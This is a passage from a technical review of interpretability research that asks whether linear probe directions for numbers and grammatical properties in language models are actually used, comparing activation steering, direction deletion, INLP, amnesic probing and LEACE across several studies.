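Heinzerling and Inui moved hidden states along single PLS components, testing each attribute on 100 people or places held out of the fit. For each person or place, they tried 80 values of α and recorded the model's answer. They made the change in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name, because later layers can partly undo a change made in one place.

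These are some of Llama 2 13B's answers for Karl Popper's birth year. A strength of 1 is the largest push.

| Strength of push | Component 1 | Component 4 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1858 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| +0.5 | 1932 | 1958 | 1964 |
| +1.0 | 1941 | 1980 | 2012 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The answers move in the expected direction, mostly in jumps. Component 1 varies most closely with birth year, but adding along component 5 changes the answers in the most orderly way. Component 6 has little effect, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

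The rank correlation measures whether a stronger push gives a larger answer, but not how much larger. For the population of Zittau, a German town, the model's normal answer was 40,000. The strongest downward push gave 12,000, and the strongest upward pushes gave 7.5 billion, roughly the world's population. The rank correlation for Zittau was still 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model jumps to figures that are common in its training text.

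The averages over 100 entities look quite different from the probe results.

| Attribute | Probe's best R² | Rank correlation of push and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Elevation had by far the worst probe of the six attributes in the original table, with an R² of 0.43, yet adding along its direction controls it at least as well as birth year. Heinzerling and Inui take the weaker control of longitude and population as a sign that the model doesn't encode them as well. By the same reasoning, elevation would be one of the best-encoded attributes, which is hard to reconcile with its low R².

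R² and the rank correlation can disagree. A high R² requires the hidden states of real towns to vary with the model's answers about them, while a high rank correlation only requires later layers to respond in a consistent order as the push gets larger. A model that has stored almost nothing about the elevation of most towns could still respond to a general signal for "more" when asked how high a town is.

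It is also unclear how far the pushed states lie outside the normal range. Heinzerling and Inui chose values of α to cover the range of real entities' positions along each component. But they added α to a state that already had a position along that component, and they did so in five consecutive layers, so the total shift could be several times larger than any natural difference.

### Side effects on other attributes

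If a direction is specific to birth year, adding along it shouldn't change the model's answers about elevation. Heinzerling and Inui tested this for nine attributes by adding along one attribute's direction and asking the model about another.

| Model | Average rank correlation, same attribute | Average rank correlation, other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

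In the 7B model, adding along one attribute's direction changes other attributes almost as consistently as it changes the intended one. The difference is larger in the 13B model, but the effects on other attributes are no smaller.

Some of these side effects are reasonable. Pushing along the birth-year direction in the 13B model also moved death years, with a rank correlation of 0.68, and arguably someone born later should die later. But such connections can't explain the overall pattern. The side effects in the 7B model have a spread of only 0.11 around their average, so unrelated pairs, such as birth year and elevation, must have substantial side effects too.

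Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model has a shared set of directions for small and large numbers, which it turns into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. The 13B model might combine these with more specific directions. This would also explain why elevation is easy to control but hard to decode. If so, the model does respond to the direction labelled "birth year", but that direction represents the size of numbers in general rather than birth year specifically.

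The averages are of rank correlations, which don't show whether a side effect is large or small. The 13B figures are also inconsistent. Heinzerling and Inui give the average of 0.85 a spread of 0.07, but if population is at 0.65 and longitude at 0.55, the standard deviation of nine values with that average must be at least 0.13. They may have calculated the two sets of figures differently. They also report no comparison with random directions, so one can't tell how much of the side effects would come from adding any vector of that size.

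### Was Cristiano born before Messi?

A direction that the model uses to recall a birth year might also matter when it compares two people's birth years. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this with yes-or-no questions about birth years, death years and latitudes, mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They left out people and places whose values the model didn't know. They fitted five-component PLS probes to the hidden states at the end of each name, and R² was above 0.8 for all three attributes.

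They shifted the hidden state at the end of the second name along the first PLS component, left the first name unchanged, and measured the share of questions on which the model's answer changed. For birth and death years, this share was clearly higher than when they used a random direction.

Their measure counts every changed answer, whichever way it changed. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half the questions. Moving the second person's birth later should turn some answers from "no" to "yes" and none from "yes" to "no". If 20 percent of all answers change, the measure gives the same score whether the push turned 40 percent of the "no" answers into "yes", as the theory predicts, or changed 20 percent of the answers in each group, which would suggest that it merely disrupted the comparison.

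The random baseline shows that the PLS direction is more disruptive than most directions, but it can't separate these two cases. It also can't rule out that the push just makes the model more likely to say "yes". One could test for that by pushing the first person's state towards a later birth instead, which should produce more "no" answers, whereas a general bias towards "yes" would not.

For latitude, adding along the PLS direction had only a slightly larger effect than adding along random ones. The model answered just 56 percent of latitude comparisons correctly with its best prompt, against about 75 percent for birth and death years, so there may have been no reliable comparison for the intervention to disrupt.

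The effect disappears about halfway through the layers. In Mistral 7B, it peaks around layer 11 and is gone by about layer 16. By then, attention has probably copied what the model needs from the second name to later tokens, so changing the name's own hidden state no longer affects the answer. The results support the conclusion that the answers are sensitive to this direction in the early layers. This is weaker than the conclusion El-Shangiti and colleagues draw, that the model first extracts both values from a linear subspace and then uses those directions to answer.

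### Pushing a sum upwards

Zhu and colleagues tried to change written numbers rather than facts about people. They gave Mistral 7B addition problems with four-digit numbers, most of which it could solve, and trained a ridge probe to predict the model's own answer from the last token of the question. They then added the probe's weights, scaled to length 2, to six consecutive layers at every token the model generated. They counted a trial as a success if the model gave a larger number than before.

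Adding along the direction at layers 14 to 19 gave the highest success rate, 0.73, far above the result of lengthening the hidden state without changing its direction. Pushing the opposite way, towards smaller numbers, gave a similar pattern across layers. So the direction has some control over whether the answer goes up or down.

The measure does not capture size. The model normally answered 2936 + 3519 correctly, giving 6455. Pushing layers 14 to 19 upwards changed the answer to 12,515, almost twice as much. Pushing layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish, and pushing layers 25 to 30 left the answer at 6455.

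Zhu and colleagues also tried to make the model give a specific new answer. They added the amount calculated to make the probe output the chosen number, but the model still gave its original answer. They suggest that the addition moved the hidden state away from the region where valid states lie.

Adding along the reading direction may be another reason. They used the shortest push that raises the probe's estimate by 1, which is w/‖w‖², scaled to the change they wanted. In the two-number example, this push is (½, −½), with a length of 0.71, while a real increase of 1 in the quantity moves the state by (1, 0), with a length of 1. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the difference can be much greater. The push can therefore raise the probe's estimate by the intended amount while barely changing the hidden state in the way a different sum would.

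Pushing along the probe's direction in late layers doesn't change the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues infer from this that the number is "simply remembered but not used" in those layers, and that the model decodes its answer from other directions. A separate experiment gives this some support. When they replaced the last token's whole hidden state after layer 20 with the state from a different sum, the answer changed a great deal, so the late hidden state evidently does determine the answer.

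The experiment used a push of the same length in every layer. Hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, because each layer adds to the sum, so a push of length 2 is large compared with an early hidden state and small compared with a late one. This alone could explain why pushing in early layers produces gibberish, pushing in middle layers has an orderly effect and pushing in late layers has no effect, whether or not the late layers use the number. Scaling the push to the normal spread of hidden states along the direction in each layer would test this.

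### Early layers against late ones

Cacioli reports a similar contrast between layers when models compare two quantities. In 200 comparison questions, Cacioli added along a ridge probe's direction for the logarithm of a number, at four strengths. Cacioli measured how much this changed the probability of the model's answer and compared the change with the effect of ten random directions. The planned version of the test, with numbers in plain digits, failed in both models. Cacioli attributes this to the models almost always answering correctly, which left little room for change.

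An unplanned follow-up used expressions such as "three dozen", which were harder for the models. Specificity is the effect of the magnitude direction divided by the average effect of the random directions.

| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 23 | 0.001 | 1.22 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
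| Mistral 7B, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 |

The distances between hidden states follow the logarithm of the number most closely in layers 23 and 22. Cacioli concludes that the models use the magnitude direction in early layers, where this pattern is weaker, but not in these late layers.

The effects are small even in the early layers. A change of 0.028 is 2.8 percentage points of probability, which would rarely change an answer. The comparison with random directions is also rough, because it uses only ten of them. A magnitude direction that was no different from a random one would still have a larger effect than all ten by chance one time in eleven.

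The paper also gives two different values for the effect at Llama's layer 23: 0.001 in the table and 0.011 in the discussion, where the effect of random directions is 0.009. The values in the discussion are probably right, because 0.011 divided by 0.009 is 1.22, which matches the specificity in the table. If so, the late effect is about 40 percent as large as the early one, and the contrast is partly due to random directions having more effect in the late layer. If 0.001 is right, the late effect is less than 4 percent of the early one.

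The Mistral results hardly support a difference in specificity, since 2.29 is not much lower than 2.85. Also, when an effect is only 0.001, a small change in either number in the ratio can change the ratio a lot.

Cacioli acknowledges that the direction is uncertain, since many other directions would fit the 26 numbers just as well, and the study didn't test them. Late layers might also use magnitude in a nonlinear way or spread it over several directions. The timing explanation for El-Shangiti and colleagues' results could apply here too. If Cacioli changed the hidden states of the numbers themselves, the model may have already passed the information on by layer 23.

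### An effect through a normally inactive pathway

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted answer by a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values

h = (x, 0, x),

and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is x. The first value copies the input, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, although the output would respond if it changed. Only the third carries x to the output.

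Taking the position along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with the input 7 and putting it into a run with the input 3 is the same as adding along v, with α equal to the difference between the two runs' positions. The hidden values change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The third value, which really carries x, stays at 3. The difference between the runs' positions came from the first value, which has no effect on the output, and the output changed through the second, which is normally inactive. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network stores x along v.

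Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names, first inside an MLP and then in the ordinary hidden state at the same layer. They swapped positions along each direction between sentences and measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that disappeared. A percentage above 100 means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

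| What they swapped | Preference lost (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| One direction in the hidden state | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only the part of it that later layers can read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Swapping one direction in the MLP has a large effect, but swapping the entire MLP state has almost none, which would be odd if the MLP carried the information. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output should make no difference, but it eliminates most of the effect. For the direction in the hidden state, the effect remains after the same removal.

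*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, because rotating its coordinates can make v the real pathway. But they think it is meaningful in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different parts of the model.

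The studies of magnitude mostly change the ordinary hidden state, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem. But adding a freely chosen amount is riskier than swapping. In the tiny network, adding to the second value alone can change the output, even though that value never varies and so contains nothing about x. A PLS direction is unlikely to point that way, because a value that hardly varies has almost no covariance with the quantity. An unpenalised probe might, because it can give such values large accidental weights.

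Swapping values between real entities would be a useful check on the birth-year results. If Popper's hidden state is given another philosopher's value along the direction, the model should answer with a year close to that philosopher's birth year. This limits the change to differences that occur between real entities, and it tests for a particular year instead of just a later one.

### A readable status that didn't move wagers

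A direction can also be easy to read and have no clear effect on the numbers a model chooses. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, in which people who gamble tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less after a loss they have settled. They described such situations to language models and asked for a next wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

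In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, they computed a direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts by subtracting the average hidden state at layer 18 for paper outcomes from the average for settled ones. A difference of averages is a carrying direction in Haufe and colleagues' sense, so the problem with probe weights doesn't arise. In 91 percent of 756 new pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction than the paper version. The figure was 81 percent for the prompts that asked for wagers.

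They then added along the direction at the last token while the model chose its wager.

| Push | Average change in wager (francs) | Average change in risk level | Median change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.09 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.01 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.08 | 0 |

Most wagers didn't change, and pushing either way along the direction raised the average wager by similar amounts. If the direction controlled the wagers, pushing one way should have lowered them.

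The push may have been too weak in some cases. If Walsh and Barkett measured positions along a direction of length 1, the natural gap between paper and settled versions was 137 in the wager prompts and 417 in the prompts used to build the direction. The strongest push would then slightly exceed the first gap but cover only about a third of the second. They argue that even a weak push should have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed. That is true on average, but they give no margins of error, and an effect of a few francs could easily go unnoticed among changes of this size. They also tested only one layer and one token position, and many responses produced under the push didn't follow the required format.

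The paper's other results better explain the lack of control. Before any controls, the model wagered 84 francs more for each standard deviation in a prompt's position along the direction. Controlling for features such as the topic and the amount of money reduced the difference to 5 francs, which was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in position and the change in wager was only 0.07. The model probably didn't base its wagers on whether an outcome was settled, in which case even a perfect direction for that status would have given no control over them.

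## Deleting a direction and finding the output unchanged

If a model uses a direction, removing that direction should damage its answers. To remove the component of a hidden state h along a direction w of length 1, researchers compute

h′ = h − (h·w)w

and let the model continue from h′. The product h·w is the hidden state's position along w, and after the deletion that position is 0 for every input. The probe that supplied w then gives the same estimate for every number, person or place. If the model's answers don't change, it is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't use the quantity.

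This conclusion is only valid if the quantity has gone from the hidden state, and deleting one direction often leaves it there.

A change in the output can mislead too, because 0 may be an unusual position along w. Suppose the hidden states have an average position of 40 with a standard deviation of 5. Setting the position to 0 moves a typical state eight standard deviations, and the later layers may fail simply because they have never encountered such a state. Setting every position to the average avoids this:

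h′ = h − ((h − h̄)·w)w,

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A deletion can also switch on a normally inactive pathway: in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, deleting v changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output from x to 0.

### Two copies of one quantity

Suppose a hidden state contains a quantity twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy, so w = (1, 0). Deleting w leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe trained on the altered states recovers y perfectly from the second copy. The output collapses if the later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second. *Refit the Probe*, by Yuhang Jiang, uses this example to argue that neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y was available throughout.

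The example depends on the choice of probe. The weights (½, ½) also predict y perfectly, and ridge regression yields them because their norm is smaller. Deleting that direction turns (y, y) into (0, 0), so one deletion removes both copies.

Removing a quantity generally requires deleting its carrying direction, not its reading direction. In the earlier example of h = (y + n, n), deleting the reading direction, (1, −1), leaves (n + y/2, n + y/2). If y and n have equal variance, a new probe for y still gets an R² of 0.2. Deleting the carrying direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, n), which contains no y.

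### Refitting after one deletion

A refit check trains a new probe on the hidden states after the deletion. Jiang ran it on small four-layer models with 128 numbers in each hidden state, trained on three tasks:

- Parity: read a string of zeros and ones, and report after each whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- Shuffles: follow three objects through a series of shuffles, and report which of the six possible orders they are in.
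- Nesting depth: read a string of brackets, and report how many are currently open, from 0 to 10.

The models were a transformer, two older recurrent networks and two versions of Mamba, a design that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

The new probes did as well as the old ones. For nesting depth in the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Across 15 combinations of task and model, each trained four times, the score stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of the 60 runs. Probes with several possible answers have several directions, and deleting all of them didn't remove the information either.

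The effect on the models' own answers varied. On nesting depth, deleting one direction cost the transformer close to a third of its accuracy, even though depth was still perfectly readable. On parity and shuffles the losses were at most 4.9 percent, which many researchers would have taken as a sign that the models didn't use what the probes read. (An appendix gives much larger losses on parity, 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, and doesn't explain the difference. The refit results are therefore more secure than the claim that the deletions did little harm.)

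Some deletions have little effect because the hidden states barely vary along the probe's direction. Jiang rescales each number in the hidden state to the same spread before fitting the probes. Converting a probe's weights back to the original scale means dividing each by the original spread, so numbers that barely vary get large weights. In Mamba-130M, a small model pretrained on text, the hidden states varied no more along the resulting parity direction than along a random one. Deleting the parity direction lowered accuracy by 0.02 percent.

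The effect of deleting a direction also depends on the layer. In the same pretrained model, a probe for nesting depth was most accurate at the last layer (99.0 percent), but deleting its direction there reduced the model's accuracy by 0.7 percent. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46 percent. Adding along a direction also tends to have little effect in late layers, so in both kinds of experiment, a null result at the layer with the best probe is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

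Another risk is that the probe and the deletion act on different vectors. A Mamba layer returns its own output and the sum from earlier layers separately, and the hidden state after the layer is the two added together. Jiang found that the earlier sum alone differs from the full hidden state by 31 percent in the middle of the network and by over 90 percent at either end. Fitting a probe to one and deleting the direction from the other would therefore show very little about whether the model uses that direction.

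### Deleting until no probe works

If one deletion isn't enough, one can keep going. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, works as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe to the hidden states.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every hidden state.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than chance on held-out items. For a quantity, this means an R² of about 0.

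The researcher then deletes all the collected directions together while the model runs. This may remove a large part of the hidden state, so for a fair test the researcher also deletes the same number of random directions and compares how much each deletion harms the model's output.

Jiang did this for the four-layer models and for two pretrained models, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. The pretrained models were first given new input and output layers and trained on the tasks. Each loss below is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost, so 1 means the model was left guessing. All values are averages over four runs.

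| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, four-layer transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, four-layer Mamba-2 | 66 of 128 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
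| Nesting depth, four-layer transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Nesting depth, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Nesting depth, Mamba-130M | 256 of 768 | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

For parity, deleting many directions instead of one reverses the earlier conclusion. Deleting one direction from Mamba-130M had almost no effect, but deleting 255 removed 89 percent of the model's accuracy above chance. Deleting random directions did hardly any damage, so the number of deletions can't explain the loss.

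The evidence from the pretrained models is somewhat limited. The new probe fell to chance in only 4 of their 16 runs before the limit of 256 directions was reached. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

Nesting depth is the only magnitude among the three targets. Deleting random directions also did a lot of harm here, so a comparison with fewer deletions is more informative. The four-layer transformer lost 0.83 of its accuracy when 32 of the probe's directions were deleted, compared with 0.04 for 32 random ones.

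The parity results are also less surprising than they look, because the deletions took place at or near the last layer, after which little remains except a rescaling step and the output layer. The output layer is normally linear, like the probe. If no linear probe can recover parity from the hidden state, the output layer will have difficulty recovering it too, so a large loss is almost guaranteed. The nesting-depth result for the four-layer transformer is better evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, because the deletion was in the first layer and three more layers followed.

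In one run of the four-layer Mamba, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought the parity probe down to 0.514, but the model lost no accuracy. The linear output layer makes this hard to explain, unless the rescaling step made parity readable again.

### Matching brackets without counting them

A second study of brackets reached nearly the opposite conclusion about nesting depth. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to continue strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. They fitted probes for nesting depth and for the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. They then deleted the probes' directions and measured how accurately the models closed brackets opened at least ten positions earlier.

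In four harder versions of the task, deleting the depth directions caused no loss. For distance, the probe's directions were less important than random ones:

| Directions deleted, out of 64 | Accuracy lost, distance probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

But when they stopped each closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket, accuracy fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random attention link. They conclude that the models use the link between matching brackets, and that depth and distance are decodable but not necessary.

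The model doesn't need depth to do well on the accuracy measure. To close a bracket correctly, it needs the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, which it can find without knowing how many others are open. Depth would help it tell when the next symbol has to be a closing bracket because the string has reached its maximum depth, but the measure doesn't seem to test that.

Sharma and colleagues report no refit check, so the hidden states may still have contained depth after the deletion. Another of their results suggests that their deletions can miss information the model needs. A probe identified the type of the bracket to be closed from the hidden state with an accuracy of 1.000, but deleting the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention link. They take this to mean that the model uses the bracket type in its attention pattern and not in the hidden state. But they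 fitted their probes after the last layer, and the output layer receives only the hidden state. The hidden state must therefore contain the bracket type in a form that the deletion left intact, and the same could be true of depth.

If Sharma and colleagues deleted the directions at that same point, the experiment also came too late to show whether attention had used depth or distance earlier. They tested this separately by removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which. Removing 8 of these directions lowered the attention on the correct bracket by 0.78 out of a possible 1. They say that the attention mechanism probably does draw on the decoded structure, which weakens their main claim. However, they report no comparison with removing random directions, which did a lot of damage elsewhere in these models.

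It's also debatable how well the probes decoded the two quantities. In the basic model, the depth probe had an R² of 0.44 and the distance probe an R² of −0.17. In the harder versions, the depth probes had an R² of 0.71 to 0.89, so the depth result for those models is more interesting.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of testing a model by removing information from its representations. This test is useful partly because models can encode properties that don't help them. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which every training example had the same value of a property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's representations.

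Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove six grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done 94 percent of the time before any deletion.

| Property removed | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word accuracy after (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
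|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe identified where phrases start and end with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information slightly improved BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removal hurt performance, though six properties are too few to establish much.

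The result for phrases holds only for this task, in which BERT could see the word it had to predict and so just had to repeat it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting the directions for the start and end of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Likewise, a model might use a magnitude direction to compare two numbers but not to copy one.

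Amnesic Probing also tested whether the deletion had removed too much, by giving the deleted label back to the model and retraining its output layer. If only the label had been removed, accuracy should return to normal. It did for the 12 parts of speech, but for grammatical relations it reached only 74 percent, which is unsurprising because 738 of 768 directions had been deleted.

### Erasing a quantity with one direction

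*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, that doesn't need repeated deletions. It relies on a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every number in the hidden state has zero covariance with the label. The theorem covers labels such as parts of speech, and extends to quantities if one scores the probe by squared error.

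A single quantity has one covariance with each number in the hidden state. Together these covariances form one direction, so removing one direction is enough. For a quantity, the LEACE formula reduces to

h′ = h − a(ŷ − ȳ),

where ŷ is the estimate from an ordinary least-squares probe, ȳ is the average of the quantity, and a is the carrying direction from Haufe and colleagues' correction. The probe works out how much of the quantity is present, and the edit removes that amount along the direction that carries it.

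In the example h = (y + n, n), where y and n both average 0, LEACE removes only y and gives (n, n). Deleting the carrying direction gives (0, n), which unnecessarily removes n from the first coordinate as well. Of all linear edits that erase the quantity, LEACE changes the hidden states least on average.

The method needs a good estimate of the covariances. With Heinzerling and Inui's 1,000 people and 5,120 dimensions, the least-squares probe would overfit, so the edit would leave birth years readable for new people. Avoiding this would require far more people than dimensions, or some form of regularisation. Either approach would also need a refit check on people not used to fit the edit. For part of speech, *LEACE* used about 4 million tokens.

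### Removing too much

INLP also tends to delete information unrelated to its target. *LEACE* cites evidence from Kumar and colleagues that INLP damages useful parts of the hidden state perpendicular to the concept. To remove part-of-speech information from BERT, INLP deleted 360 directions and still left some of that information readable, while LEACE deleted 17.

The conclusion depended on the deletion method. Removing part-of-speech information with INLP did the most damage at layer 6. Removing it with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Relying on INLP alone would have put the model's use of grammar in the wrong half of the network.

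The LEACE experiments also removed information about parts of speech from every layer of larger models and measured how many bits the models then needed to predict each byte of text, with fewer bits meaning better predictions. SAL is an older erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between the numbers in a hidden state.

| Model | Normal | Random directions deleted | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
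|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is. After LEACE, both Pythia models do worse than that predictor. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than one that uses no grammar, so even this careful method seems to have broken something else.

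Erasing an attribute also removes most of any other attribute that is strongly correlated with it. If birth year has a correlation of 0.98 with the start of a person's career, then after a complete erasure of birth year no linear probe can predict the start of the career with an R² above 1 − 0.98², or 0.04. The erasure would reduce the performance of a model that used only the career start almost as much as that of a model that used birth year. Erasure is therefore no better than probing at showing which of the two attributes a model uses.

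*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant called SPLINCE that erases one attribute while preserving the hidden states' covariance with another. In principle, one could use it to erase a city's fame but keep the link to its population. If the model's answers about population then stayed the same, they probably would not come from fame.

### Digits, later layers and other routes

Even a complete linear erasure may leave the quantity in another form. In the digit code from earlier, twenty on/off features store the numbers from 0 to 99. After LEACE erases the number's value, no linear probe can predict it. But the edit changes no feature by more than 0.27, while the difference between on and off is 1. A separate linear classifier for each digit can still detect perfectly whether its feature is on. Together the classifiers give the exact number, and a later layer could recover it the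 same way.

An erasure applies only to the target and type of probe used. Erasing a number's value needn't erase its logarithm, digits or rank. Even when no linear probe can beat a constant guess on squared error, a linear score might still put items in roughly the right order. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point about yes-or-no attributes. Methods for erasing nonlinear information exist, but *LEACE* notes that those designed against one kind of nonlinear probe don't work well against others.

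Later layers may also restore what the deletion removed. Researchers call this self-repair when it brings the model's output back towards normal. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT and fitted new probes to the layers after it. The new probes were 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual after removal from any of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points less accurate after removal from higher layers. When they hid the word and removed its part of speech from the second layer, later probes never exceeded about 42 percent accuracy, presumably because BERT could no longer work out the part of speech from the word.

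A model reading a written number is like BERT when the word is visible in the input. The digits are still in the text, so later layers may be able to recompute the number's size after an edit erases it. LEACE addresses this by erasing at each layer in order. It fits an edit at the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the altered states, fits a new edit there, and continues to the last layer. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model wouldn't work as well, because each edit changes what the later layers contain.

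The output can also stay the same because the information takes another route through the network. Sharma and colleagues trained four small transformers to match a verb to its subject. In three of them, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model could also get the information through its first layer, and failed only when they blocked this attention in both layers. A researcher who blocked only the second layer would have wrongly concluded that this model didn't need attention from the verb to the subject. Similarly, attention may have copied a person's birth year from the name to later tokens before the layer where researchers delete the direction.

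### Numeric answers in large models

None of these experiments deletes a magnitude direction from a large pretrained model and then checks the model's numeric answers. Heinzerling and Inui, Zhu and colleagues, and Cacioli tested their directions by shifting activations along them. The deletion experiments either use small models trained on artificial tasks or remove grammatical information. A few recent studies come closer, but each differs in an important way.

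In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a large model, Gemma 2 9B, but their probe was for whether a statement is true, not for a quantity. They deleted features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of features from a large dictionary. Deleting features that matched the probe's weights but had little influence on the model's output changed 6 percent of its true-or-false answers. Deleting features that closely matched the weights and strongly influenced the output changed 13 to 27 percent, and deleting random features changed 1 percent.

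Choosing features by their activity as well as by the probe's weights raised the share of changed answers from 6 to 18 percent. As with reading and carrying directions, the weights alone are a poor guide to what matters in the model.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a task with numerical answers, but the test copies hidden states instead of deleting a direction. The model had to continue sequences in which the differences between successive numbers repeat, such as +2, −5 and +7. Probes could read the relevant difference with an R² above 0.8 in many layers. When the researchers copied hidden states from a real sequence into a run that contained only the number 100, the model became more likely to answer 100 plus the copied difference. This shows that the copied state can produce the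 answer when the rest of the set-up is right. Chowdhury and colleagues describe this kind of test as showing what is necessary, but the model might be able to produce the answer without that state.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of symbols from a system that moves between unseen states. The answers were symbols, but the best predictions depend on the probability of each state, so the probed quantities were numbers. When the symbols were noisy and the system changed state slowly, probes could read the probabilities well in the first three layers of Qwen3 1.7B, but swapping in the whole hidden state from another sequence at those layers didn't change the prediction as expected. The swap worked in later layers. After an early swap, the later layers could presumably still gather what they needed from the other tokens.

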